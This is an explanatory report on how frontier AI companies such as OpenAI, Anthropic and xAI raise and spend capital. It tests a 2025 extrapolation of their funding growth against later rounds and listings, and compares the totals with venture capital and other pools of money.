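# Capital Raised by Frontier AI Companies and Whether It Can Keep Pace with Scaling

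## How frontier AI companies raise and spend money

Frontier AI companies develop general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Their largest expense is compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train models and run them for customers. For most of their history, OpenAI and Anthropic have spent more than they earned, and investors and lenders have covered the difference. Their costs rise every year, so the pace of AI development depends partly on how much more money investors can supply.

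### From an investor's dollar to a chip

If Anthropic spends an investor's dollar the way it spent money in 2025, about 70 cents goes to compute and 30 cents to staff and everything else. Most of the compute money goes to cloud providers, which own data centres and rent out the machines inside them. These providers have already paid for the buildings, power supply and servers. *The finances of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership. The server money goes to chip companies such as Nvidia and Broadcom, and from them to their own suppliers. Memory now makes up 63% of the component cost of an AI chip, up from 52% in early 2024.

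Revenue joins the chain at the AI company. Customers pay for subscriptions or for the amount of text a model processes, and the company spends their money and the investors' money on the same bills. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026. (Annualised revenue is the revenue of a recent month or quarter multiplied up to a year.)

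Some of that revenue comes through cloud providers, which sell access to the models alongside their own services. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. A cloud provider can also be a shareholder. When Anthropic sold its shares to the public in November 2026, it planned to sell another $26 billion worth privately to buyers that included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported. All three sell chips or computing power. If a supplier invests in a customer and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products, the arrangement is called circular financing, and part of the investment returns to the supplier as revenue.

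OpenAI and Anthropic are independent, so outsiders can follow their fundraising round by round. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI do not hold their own funding rounds. Their parent companies decide how many chips and how much money to give them, and seldom publish the amounts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* could only place DeepMind's compute in late 2025 between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents (one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip), because Epoch does not know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and other products. xAI's parent, SpaceX, raised about $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, but it sold shares in the whole company, including its rocket business, so this was not a funding round for xAI specifically.

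Large technology companies used to pay for AI infrastructure out of profits, but that has changed. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, and all except Microsoft spent more than the cash their operations brought in, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. They rent much of what they build to others, so adding their capital expenditure to the compute bills of OpenAI and Anthropic counts some of the same chips twice.

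### Equity, debt, valuation and dilution

Equity is money that an investor gives a company in exchange for a share of ownership, and the company does not have to pay it back. An investor who pays $1 billion for a tenth of a company owns a tenth of whatever the company is later worth, and loses the billion if the company fails.

Debt is money that the borrower must repay with interest. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a 2026 loan for chips that Anthropic would lease. Lenders charged 8.5% a year on the riskiest $4.5 billion of the loan, or about $380 million in annual interest, which the borrower must pay even in bad years.

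A valuation is the price investors put on a whole company when they buy part of it. In the notes to its database of AI companies, Epoch AI gives the example of a company that raises $1 billion at a "post-money" valuation of $10 billion. Its "pre-money" valuation, before the new investment, was about $9 billion. The $10 billion is the price per share multiplied by the total number of shares, not an amount anyone has paid. A valuation also depends on which shares are counted. At the end of its first day on the stock exchange, Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion based on its outstanding shares. It was worth $1.8 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which adds shares that employees and others have a right to receive, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

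Dilution is the fraction of the company that existing owners give up when it sells new shares. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. The new investors received 65/965 of the company, or 6.7%, so an owner who held 10% before the round held about 9.3% after it. If the company had been worth only $100 billion including the new money, the same investment would have bought 65% of it. A company whose valuation rises quickly can therefore raise far larger sums without its founders and early backers losing control, and a fall in valuations would immediately make fundraising harder.

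Investors have both a stock of assets, which is the amount they hold at one moment, and a flow of new investment, which is the amount they invest per year. For example, a pension fund might hold $500 billion of assets and newly invest $25 billion a year. An AI company that needs $50 billion this year needs a tenth of the fund's assets but twice the fund's new investment for the year, so the fund would have to sell other assets to supply the full amount.

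### Announced, committed and received

News reports often give a single number for a deal that has several. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American data centres. Investors later made a legal commitment to lend $34.5 billion to buy chip systems for the programme. They release the money in roughly 16 stages as the systems arrive, and Epoch AI expected them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. The borrower is a separate company that owns the systems and leases them to Anthropic, so the debt pays for Anthropic's compute but does not belong in a total of what Anthropic itself has raised.

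Sums under negotiation are even weaker evidence of available capital. OpenAI was reportedly seeking a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion in its latest round, according to The Paypers. It receives no money from the round until the round closes.

A company raises money when it issues new shares, but not when an employee or founder sells existing ones. The money from such a sale, which investors call a secondary sale, goes to the seller.

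Both points affect the figures for Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Press accounts put the IPO at $81 billion, or $107 billion with the private sale. The $81 billion included more than 23 million shares that belonged to Anthropic's seven founders, worth about $2 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. It excluded another 147 million shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy from the company. The banks bought all of them, which brought the total to 1.127 billion shares, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed on 20 November. Excluding the founders' shares, Anthropic sold about $91.5 billion of stock. The private sale also closed, and if it raised the planned $26 billion, the company received a little over $117 billion before fees.

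### Why the bills keep growing

AI developers have made much of their progress by scaling, which means training each generation of models with more compute than the last. Better models attract more customers, and serving them also takes more compute.

*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You that Epoch AI published in November 2026, estimates that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. Epoch's database of such figures covers the running cost of compute and excludes capital expenses such as building data centres. Its entries so far come mostly from reported cloud bills.

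Other figures support the estimate for Anthropic. Hindustan Times reported that the company's IPO filing put compute at 251% of sales in the first quarter of 2025 and 48% in the second quarter of 2026. Based on revenue in those quarters, compute spending rose from about $0.9 billion to $5.6 billion, which is also slightly more than fourfold a year. The jump to nearly $10 billion in the next quarter is steep, though, and the "infrastructure" in Epoch's figure may include costs that the filing does not count as compute.

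Less public evidence is available for OpenAI. OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 would reportedly exceed $15 billion, about three times that of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times the 2025 figure.

The gap between the two growth rates deserves less weight than the rates themselves. When a customer uses Anthropic's model, Claude, through a partner's cloud, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue and pays for the compute. Before 2026, OpenAI counted 20% of such a sale as revenue and did not pay for the compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Anthropic's compute spending therefore includes a kind of usage that OpenAI's left out. Spending is also an imperfect measure of computing power. Anthropic has lately paid higher prices for scarce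 capacity, and when prices rise, a compute bill can quadruple while the number of machines grows more slowly.

The $117 billion from Anthropic's listing would pay for almost three years of compute at $40 billion a year, but only about 14 months if spending started at that rate and quadrupled every year. These estimates leave out revenue, which by mid-2026 was about twice Anthropic's compute bill, but they show why the company might sell more shares even after a record-breaking sale.

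Detailed spending information is available for only a few of the companies. Epoch AI broke down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The percentages below are calculated from its dollar figures.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
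| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | counted under staff | 27% | 15% |

Research and training was the largest expense at all three companies. This makes it harder for them to fund themselves from customer revenue alone, because a developer must pay for a model before earning anything from it.

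The Chinese figures come from documents that the two companies had to publish for their January 2026 listings, while Epoch assembled the Anthropic column from press reports. Epoch added a projected operating loss of $5.2 billion to $4.5 billion of revenue to get total spending. It took a reported gross margin of 40% to mean that the other 60% of revenue, $2.7 billion, went on running models for customers. Epoch calls the result "somewhat speculative", but its two compute items add up to $6.8 billion, which is close to the leaked figure. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* reports that accounts leaked before the IPO showed $7.3 billion spent on infrastructure in 2025.

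The balance may since have moved further towards research. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* cites a November 2026 Financial Times report that only about a quarter of Anthropic's computing capacity served paying customers. Serving customers took about 40% of compute spending in 2025, but that is a share of cost rather than capacity, so the two figures don't show a precise trend.

### Renting compute and owning it

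OpenAI and Anthropic have rented nearly all of their compute, mostly from the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI's Josh You and two colleagues estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Renting lets an AI company avoid the $38 billion up-front cost of a gigawatt and pay as it uses the machines, although many contracts oblige it to pay for years whether or not it uses them. The company also pays the owner's profit margin and is exposed to higher prices when capacity is short. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for the use of its Nvidia chips, which makes a direct competitor one of Anthropic's main suppliers.

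Anthropic has begun buying chips from suppliers such as Broadcom and installing them in rented data centres, under a programme called Anthropic Direct. Hindustan Times expects this to hold down operating costs but absorb much of the cash the company would otherwise generate.

As AI companies buy more compute and rent less, their yearly compute expenses will understate the money they need to raise. If a company buys $20 billion of chips and expects them to last five years, its accounts show an expense of $4 billion a year, but the company or a lender has to provide the full $20 billion at the start.

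### Where the figures come from

Stock-exchange filings are the most reliable source on a company's finances, because the company faces legal penalties for misstatements in them. Until recently there were hardly any for frontier AI companies, but Anthropic, one of the two large independent ones, now has a prospectus. OpenAI, the other, remains private, and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from its own statements and from journalists with access to insiders or documents.

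Epoch AI gathers all three kinds of evidence in its free database of AI companies, which covers funding, revenue, staff, compute spending and usage. It relies on public reports rather than commercial databases so anyone can check the sources, and it rates each entry "Confident" or "Likely" based on who made the claim and how specific it was. Its chart of funding rounds shows only closed rounds, but its tables sometimes include deals still under discussion. The database covers debt as well as equity. It also includes the larger secondary sales, which need to be excluded from any total of capital raised. Epoch does not adjust for inflation, and it warns that no single entry is completely reliable because companies sometimes make false claims.

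Revenue figures need particular care. Josh You and Lynette Bye point out that Anthropic books the full price of sales through cloud platforms, which inflates its reported revenue relative to OpenAI's. Headcounts can also vary by source. *Trends in economic inputs to AI*, a 2025 LessWrong post that extrapolated the companies' funding and staff, noted that market-research firms often report more employees than the press accounts Epoch uses, but could not explain the difference.

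Epoch's funding data also focuses on companies whose main business is AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so it does not count what Google or Meta spends on its own laboratory. By September 2025, Epoch had identified nearly $100 billion of debt and equity raised by all the companies it followed since their founding. Fourteen months later, Anthropic raised more than that in one week.

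## How fast the capital raised has grown, and when the trend would exceed each pool of money

In September 2025 Jeffrey Heninger published *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, written for MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. He added up the money that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had received, estimated how fast each total was growing, and compared the projected totals with the wealth of the investors who might supply them. He concluded that the companies could exhaust US venture capital in mid-2027 and all the world's wealth in 2033. The forecast can now be checked against a further fifteen months of fundraising.

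### Heninger's totals and projections

Heninger took his data from publicly reported funding rounds, which market-data firms such as Tracxn collect. OpenAI had raised about $62 billion in total, Anthropic about $30 billion and xAI about $22 billion. These totals were growing 2.2x a year at OpenAI, 3.5x at Anthropic and 3.3x at xAI. At those rates, OpenAI's total doubles every ten or eleven months and the other two about every seven months.

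He left out Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, which don't hold their own funding rounds. He also left out the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The only figure he found for it was a US congressional report's estimate that the company had received $420 million from the hedge fund that owns it.

He then extended the three trends to dates from forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. For example, a company announces AGI in July 2027 in the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, and forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI in July 2033. The combined column below adds the three projections together.

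| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI | Combined | Pool of money for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 (actual) | $62 billion | $30 billion | $22 billion | $114 billion | |
| July 2027 | $280 billion | $270 billion | $230 billion | $780 billion | US venture capital under management: $1.2 trillion |
| July 2030 | $3 trillion | $12 trillion | $8 trillion | $23 trillion | Sovereign wealth funds: $14.3 trillion |
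| July 2033 | $34 trillion | $520 trillion | $310 trillion | $864 trillion | Global wealth: about $500 trillion |

By July 2027 the three companies would have raised the equivalent of over 60% of all US venture capital. By July 2030 they would have raised more than the total held by sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds), and more than a third of either the US bond market ($58.2 trillion) or the US stock market ($62.2 trillion). Heninger did not say whether the 2030 sum was unreasonable, since that depends on how much money investors could move from bonds and stocks into AI.

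To stay on trend in 2033, the three companies would need more new capital that year than the world currently produces in a year, which Heninger put at $111 trillion. This would be impossible without an enormous increase in the world's wealth. Heninger argued that AI would have to generate most of the money, and that companies that did not earn a significant fraction of world output would run out of capital before 2033.

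### Calculating when a total passes a pool

Suppose a company has raised K₀ so far and its total grows by a factor of g every year. After t years the total is:

K(t) = K₀ × gᵗ

The company passes a pool of size P when K(t) equals P. Solving for t gives the crossing time:

t = ln(P / K₀) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm.

For example, the three companies together have a K₀ of $114 billion, and US venture capital funds manage $1.2 trillion. Heninger did not fit a growth rate to the combined total, but his projections imply about 2.9x a year up to July 2027, 3.0x up to July 2030 and 3.1x up to July 2033. The rate rises because the fastest-growing company makes up a growing share of the total. The venture capital pool is 10.5 times K₀, so with g = 3, t = ln(10.5)/ln(3) = 2.35/1.10 = 2.14 years. Counting from September 2025, the total raised by the three companies would match the pool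 by October 2027.

A different growth rate moves the date a long way, as the same calculation for three rates and three pools shows.

| Pool | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US venture capital, $1.2 trillion | January 2029 | October 2027 | July 2027 |
| Sovereign wealth funds, $14.3 trillion | August 2032 | January 2030 | July 2029 |
| Global wealth, $500 trillion | October 2037 | April 2033 | May 2032 |

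Assuming that capital raised grows 2x a year rather than 3.5x delays the first date by a year and a half and the last by more than five years. The size of each pool and its growth matter much less. At 3x growth, doubling the money that US venture capital funds manage would delay the crossing by only about eight months. If the world's wealth grew by 7% a year, the crossing in the bottom row would move from April to October 2033. Estimates of these dates would therefore improve most from a better estimate of how fast capital raised is growing, which is the input with the least data.

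The formula starts from the latest total, so its values differ slightly from Heninger's, which come from a fitted line that need not pass through the most recent data point. For July 2027, the formula gives roughly $260 billion for OpenAI, $300 billion for Anthropic and $195 billion for xAI, while Heninger gives $280 billion, $270 billion and $230 billion. The combined totals differ by only a few percent.

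### OpenAI's rounds

OpenAI has long announced more money than it had in hand. Its backers pledged $1 billion when it started as a nonprofit in 2015, but had contributed only around $130 million by 2019, according to Founded's *Backed by Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank*. In March 2025, OpenAI announced a $40 billion round, the largest in Heninger's data. It received $10 billion then and expected the other $30 billion by the end of the year, though $20 billion of that depended on a restructuring of the company. Heninger's total of $62 billion includes the full $40 billion.

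This probably explains why his total for three companies, $114 billion, is higher than the nearly $100 billion that Epoch AI had counted for all the companies it followed that September.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced its next, far larger round, with $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. Other investors then added about $12 billion. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that the final terms were $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. Amazon would pay $35 billion of its share only if OpenAI went public or reached a technological milestone. When the round closed, The Information, a technology news site, warned that much of the money would not reach OpenAI for some time.

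SaaStr, a site for software founders, estimated that OpenAI received about $37 billion at the close: $15 billion from Amazon, $10 billion from SoftBank and $12 billion from the other investors. SoftBank paid $10 billion in each of April, July and October, according to Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026), and CNA's *SoftBank completes final phase of $30 billion investment in OpenAI* confirmed that the last payment completed the commitment. The July and October payments bring the total received to about $57 billion.

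Nvidia's $30 billion is harder to classify. SaaStr, a commentator rather than a party to the deal, describes it as credits for computing hardware, not cash. Counting it in full would raise the received total to $87 billion. OpenAI has probably not yet received Amazon's conditional $35 billion, since it has postponed its listing to the first half of 2027.

In September 2026 OpenAI sought at least $30 billion more at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It found too few buyers, and cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. Investors had wired about $11 billion by 6 November, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Nairametrics. A week later 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited a CNBC figure of $15 billion. The two reports may describe different days. After Anthropic's listing, TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding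 target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI was still struggling to close the round and that some analysts expected a further cut in the valuation.

This is the first time in the record that OpenAI has had to accept less than it asked for. It is weak evidence of a general limit, because investors in the same market bought a record amount of Anthropic's stock that month.

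### Anthropic's and xAI's rounds

Anthropic's total is easier to establish because the company had to publish it. By 30 June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion, according to the prospectus figures in Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Subtracting the $65 billion round of May 2026 and the $30 billion Heninger found for the company's whole history up to September 2025 leaves about $46 billion for the months in between. Some of that came before the end of 2025, since CB Insights' *AI of the tiger* (2026), a newsletter from a market-research firm, counted $32.5 billion for Anthropic in 2025 alone. CB Insights also noted an announcement in January 2026 that Anthropic would raise another $10 billion.

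By Anthropic's figures, its November listing and private sale to seven technology companies raised $117.6 billion before fees. That brings the total it has raised to about $259 billion.

Amazon has agreed to invest up to $20 billion more in Anthropic, on top of at least $13 billion already invested, and Google has committed up to $40 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, according to documents that accompanied the prospectus, as reported in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Some of this money may already be in the $259 billion total, so adding the full $60 billion could count some of it twice.

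xAI raised $20 billion in January 2026, but only $7.5 billion of it was equity, according to CB Insights. The Saudi company Humain supplied $3 billion of the round. Its separate funding record ends with the merger into SpaceX, whose listing in June raised $75 billion at first and $85.7 billion once the banks had used their option to buy more shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

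The table lists the large rounds in order. Amounts received are as of early December 2026.

| Date | Company | Announced | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding to September 2025 | OpenAI | $62 billion, including $40 billion in March 2025 | $62 billion, the last of it due by the end of 2025 |
| Founding to September 2025 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Founding to September 2025 | xAI | $22 billion | $22 billion |
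| September 2025 to May 2026 | Anthropic | Several rounds, including $10 billion announced in January 2026 | About $46 billion (calculated) |
| January 2026 | xAI | $20 billion, of which $7.5 billion equity | $20 billion |
| February to March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $57 billion, or $87 billion with Nvidia's share |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $65 billion |
| June 2026 | SpaceX, including xAI | $75 billion | $85.7 billion for the whole company |
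| November 2026 | OpenAI | Up to $20 billion | $11–15 billion |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | $107 billion, including the founders' shares | $117.6 billion |

OpenAI has announced about $204 billion in funding over its lifetime and received between $130 billion and $164 billion. Anthropic had announced less until this year but has received far more.

### Comparing the forecast with the outcome

The next table projects Heninger's September 2025 totals 1.25 years forward, to 1 December 2026, at his growth rates and compares the results with the money received. The growth multiple since September 2025 comes from solving the formula for g, so it uses only the first and last totals rather than a fit to every round.

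| | Trend for December 2026 | Received by then | Heninger's growth multiple | Growth multiple since September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $166 billion | $130–164 billion | 2.2x | 1.8x–2.2x |
| Anthropic | $143 billion | $259 billion | 3.5x | 5.6x |
| xAI, without SpaceX's listing | $97 billion | $42 billion | 3.3x | 1.7x |
| Combined | $406 billion | $431–465 billion | about 3x | 2.9x–3.1x |

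The combined forecast has been more accurate than the individual ones. Together, the three companies have received slightly more than the trend predicted, and their total is still roughly tripling each year. Anthropic, which accounts for more than half of that total, has raised 80% more than its trend predicted, making up for the shortfall at the other two.

OpenAI's figure depends on how one treats the money it was still owed in September 2025. If the $62 billion is dated to the end of 2025, when the last instalments were due, OpenAI's total has since grown 2.2x to 2.9x a year, which is at or above Heninger's rate. Dating it this way would also push the combined multiple above 3x.

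xAI's growth can't really be measured any more. Counting all of SpaceX's listing as money for AI would raise its multiple from 1.7x to 4.1x, and the true figure lies somewhere in between.

Heninger's dates for when the combined total would exceed each pool of money therefore still hold. If that total is about $450 billion in December 2026 and triples each year, it would pass $1.2 trillion in October 2027 and $14.3 trillion in January 2030.

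However, one of Heninger's assessments now looks wrong. Soon after he published the post, the press reported OpenAI's new financial projections, and he commented that the company seemed to have enough capital to last until 2027, when it would begin to generate cash. He cautioned that this assumed compute made up most of its costs. OpenAI later sought about twice as much money in one round as it had raised in its entire history, and TechCentral.ie reports a recent quarterly operating loss of around $13.5 billion.

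### How far a single round moves the trend

Each company has closed only a handful of rounds that matter, and each new one has been large compared with everything before it. A growth multiple therefore depends heavily on the day someone calculates it. Anthropic is the clearest case. Measured from Heninger's $30 billion in September 2025, its total was growing at these rates:

| Date of measurement | Total raised | Growth multiple since September 2025 |
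|---|---|---|
| Just before the May 2026 round | $76 billion | 3.6x |
| Just after it | $141 billion | 8.2x |
| Just before the November 2026 listing | $141 billion | 3.6x |
| Just after it | $259 billion | 5.9x |

(These figures assume that the May round arrived in full at once, and that Anthropic received nothing else between then and the listing.)

Just before each of its two largest fundraisings, Anthropic was almost exactly on Heninger's 3.5x trend. The earlier table shows 5.6x mostly because the measurement was taken eleven days after a record share sale. If Anthropic raised nothing until late May 2027, it would be back on the 3.5x trend. At 5.6x, the capital raised by Anthropic alone would pass the assets of every sovereign wealth fund in early 2029, but there is little reason to take that date seriously.

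There are also too few rounds to tell whether growth is still steadily exponential or has begun to slow. OpenAI's trouble with its latest round might be the start of a slowdown or a dispute about the company's valuation. Either way, it changes the total by less than $20 billion, too little to show up in a trend fitted to hundreds of billions.

### What the trend leaves out

Heninger introduced his projections by saying that he would "recklessly extrapolate". None of the companies he studied had to publish accounts at the time. He thought their public statements could be imprecise or selective but were unlikely to be false, since investors could sue for fraud. He trusted the funding data more than his data on staff or revenue, because companies usually announce their funding rounds. He stressed that capital is an input to AI development and does not measure the value AI produces, and he made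 no prediction about what would happen if the money ran out.

He singled out one assumption as most important: that the companies spend what they raise, so that capital received is proportional to capital needed. Anthropic's prospectus contradicts this. The company still held $131.7 billion of its $141.1 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June 2026, according to the passage the blogger thezvi quotes. Its compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of the year, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports, and the May round alone raised more than seven times that amount.

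A reader who replied to Heninger's post had raised the related objection that AI companies raise as much as investors will give them while valuations are high, then adjust their spending when growth slows. If so, the rising totals would reflect investors' optimism more than the cost of AI development. Anthropic's cash holdings support this reading, although the company has also signed compute contracts that will cost far more than it holds. OpenAI's operating losses fit Heninger's assumption better. For the three companies together, the trend in capital raised probably overstates how fast spending has grown so far.

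Comparing the trend with separate pools of money is also imperfect because the pools overlap. SoftBank's $30 billion counts as an investment by a technology investor, but SoftBank borrowed to make it. It drew $30 billion from a bridge loan, which it meant to replace with longer-term debt, and repaid the loan by mid-September. The final $10 billion payment to OpenAI came from bonds that SoftBank had sold to foreign investors, according to Observer. Bond buyers thus supplied money that appears in OpenAI's accounts as equity. Such borrowing can let AI companies raise more than one pool could supply, but the same money should be counted only once.

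Heninger's comparison is also generous to the companies because it sets the running total against investors' whole stock of assets rather than their yearly flow of new investment. Under the formula, the new money needed in a single year is K × (g − 1). At 3x growth, companies that have raised $450 billion would have to raise another $900 billion by December 2027. They received between $317 billion and $351 billion in the fifteen months after September 2025, and $900 billion is almost ten times the size of Anthropic's public offering, the largest ever held. Even at 2x growth, they would need $450 billion in a year, and investors could fail to supply that much long before the total reached the size of any pool in Heninger's table.

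## Venture capital funds and the technology companies that invest alongside them

Venture capital is money that specialised funds invest in young private companies in exchange for shares. It was the smallest pool of capital in Heninger's comparison. If the total raised by the leading AI companies keeps tripling, in October 2027 it would pass the $1.2 trillion he counted for US venture funds. That figure overstates what the funds can still invest, because they have already invested most of it. Venture funds have also supplied only a small part of the largest AI funding rounds. Much of the rest came from companies that sell OpenAI and Anthropic their chips and computing power.

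### How a venture fund works

A venture firm raises a fund from outside investors, called limited partners, such as pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families. Each commits a sum at the start, and the firm collects it in instalments over the first three to five years as it finds companies to back. A fund usually lasts about ten years, with an option to extend it by a year or two, and by the end the firm should have sold its shares and paid out the proceeds. The firm typically keeps about 20% of the profits and charges around 2% of the fund a year, so a $1 billion fund may have only $850 million to invest.

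Most start-ups fail or return little, so a fund's agreement with its investors usually caps the share that can go into one company, often at 10–20%. The largest US venture fund to close in 2025 raised $4.6 billion, according to the yearbook of the industry's trade association, NVCA (2026). With a 15% cap, it could put $690 million into one company. OpenAI announced a $122 billion round this spring, which would have taken 177 funds of that size to fill, each investing up to its cap. With the same cap, the median fund, at just under $26 million, could have invested less than $4 million.

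Firms commonly get around the cap by raising much larger funds or by inviting their limited partners to buy shares in a single company directly, alongside the fund. Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive Capital and Founders Fund together raised $34.8 billion in the first half of 2026, 48% of the US venture fundraising total, according to the data firm PitchBook (2026). In a commentary in the same report, Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan compares the largest firms' strategy to private infrastructure finance, with very large, long-term investments.

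The ten-year life also causes trouble, because start-ups now stay private for longer. The median company that listed in 2025 did so 7.85 years after its first venture round, a record. Until a company lists or finds a buyer, its investors get no cash back, and many limited partners rely on that cash to fund their next commitment. They last received more than they paid in during 2020. From 2021 to 2024 they paid in $160 billion more than they got back, and in the first three quarters of 2025 they paid in $72.6 billion and received $27.6 billion. (NVCA's summary gives a shortfall of $322 billion for 2022 to 2024 alone, but that number matches the total the investors paid in. The yearly figures imply a shortfall of about $152 billion.)

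### What the funds hold and what they can invest

US venture funds managed $1.38 trillion at the end of 2025, slightly more than Heninger's figure. Of this, $1.08 trillion was the estimated value of shares they already owned. The other $299.3 billion was dry powder, money that investors have promised but the funds have not yet invested. Only dry powder can pay for a new round, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have already received more than $299.3 billion between them.

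The value of the shares also depends on start-up valuations. In 2021, limited partners paid in only $8.2 billion more than they received, but the estimated value of the funds' holdings rose by $389 billion, nearly all of it from higher valuations. The holdings include stakes in the AI companies themselves, so a higher valuation for Anthropic makes the pool look larger without giving any fund more money to invest in the company.

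Venture capital funds of $500 million or more held 58.7% of dry powder (capital committed to funds but not yet invested) in late 2025, up from 39.9% a decade earlier, according to PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025).

New commitments each year are smaller still. US funds raised a record $222.7 billion in 2022 but $67 billion in 2025. PitchBook's later count for 2025, which covers more funds, is $74.9 billion. US fundraising recovered to $108.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and funds of $500 million or more raised 78.1% of it, according to NVCA's third-quarter update (2026). Worldwide, 1,204 funds raised $157.9 billion in the same period, according to KPMG figures in UDN's *全球創投單季投資1,709億美元 AI資金從模型流向算力、能源* (2026).

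At that pace, the world's venture funds would raise about $210 billion in a year. If the AI companies' total kept tripling, they would need about $900 billion of new money by December 2027. Even if venture funds gave them every dollar they raised, it would cover less than a quarter of that amount.

The stock-market listings of SpaceX and Anthropic should help the funds somewhat. For example, funds that together owned 5% of a company worth $1.3 trillion would hold $65 billion of shares, about as much as all US venture funds raised in 2025. But early investors usually cannot sell until some months after a listing, so limited partners will probably not see much cash until 2027. PitchBook also expects a large portion of investors to receive nothing, because they never owned shares in these few companies.

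### AI's share of venture investment

Venture investment statistics count the full amount of each funding round, regardless of who invests. These totals have grown very fast, and AI companies account for nearly all of the growth. Data firms report different amounts because they define a venture deal differently.

| Data from | Area | January–September 2026 | July–September 2026 | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
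| PitchBook and NVCA | US | $515.8 billion | $98.4 billion | 82.7% over nine months |
| Crunchbase | World | $679 billion | $159 billion | Almost two thirds in the third quarter |
| CB Insights | World | $698.3 billion | $187.2 billion | 71% over nine months, 55% in the third quarter |
| KPMG | World | $728.3 billion | $170.9 billion | |

The Crunchbase totals come from National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026), and Crunchbase's figure for AI's share comes from International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) reported the CB Insights figures, and Newmoney's *KPMG* (2026) reported KPMG's nine-month total.

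AI companies took 51% of the world's venture funding in the first three quarters of 2025, according to CB Insights figures cited in Foley & Lardner's *What’s new in venture capital?* (2025). In the US, which received most of the world's AI funding, their share for the full year was 65.4%.

In the first quarter of 2026, AI companies raised $242 billion of the $300 billion in venture capital invested worldwide, or about 80%, according to Crunchbase data in Digital Applied (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the driverless-car company Waymo together raised $188 billion. Digital Applied gives this as 65% of the total, although the rounded figures work out at 63%. Anthropic's $30 billion round alone was larger than all the quarter's US deals under $100 million combined, according to GamesBeat's *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records* (2026).

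However, the first-quarter figures include all $122 billion of OpenAI's round, though the company received only about $37 billion at the close. Without the other $85 billion, the world total would have been $215 billion, and AI's share would have been 73%.

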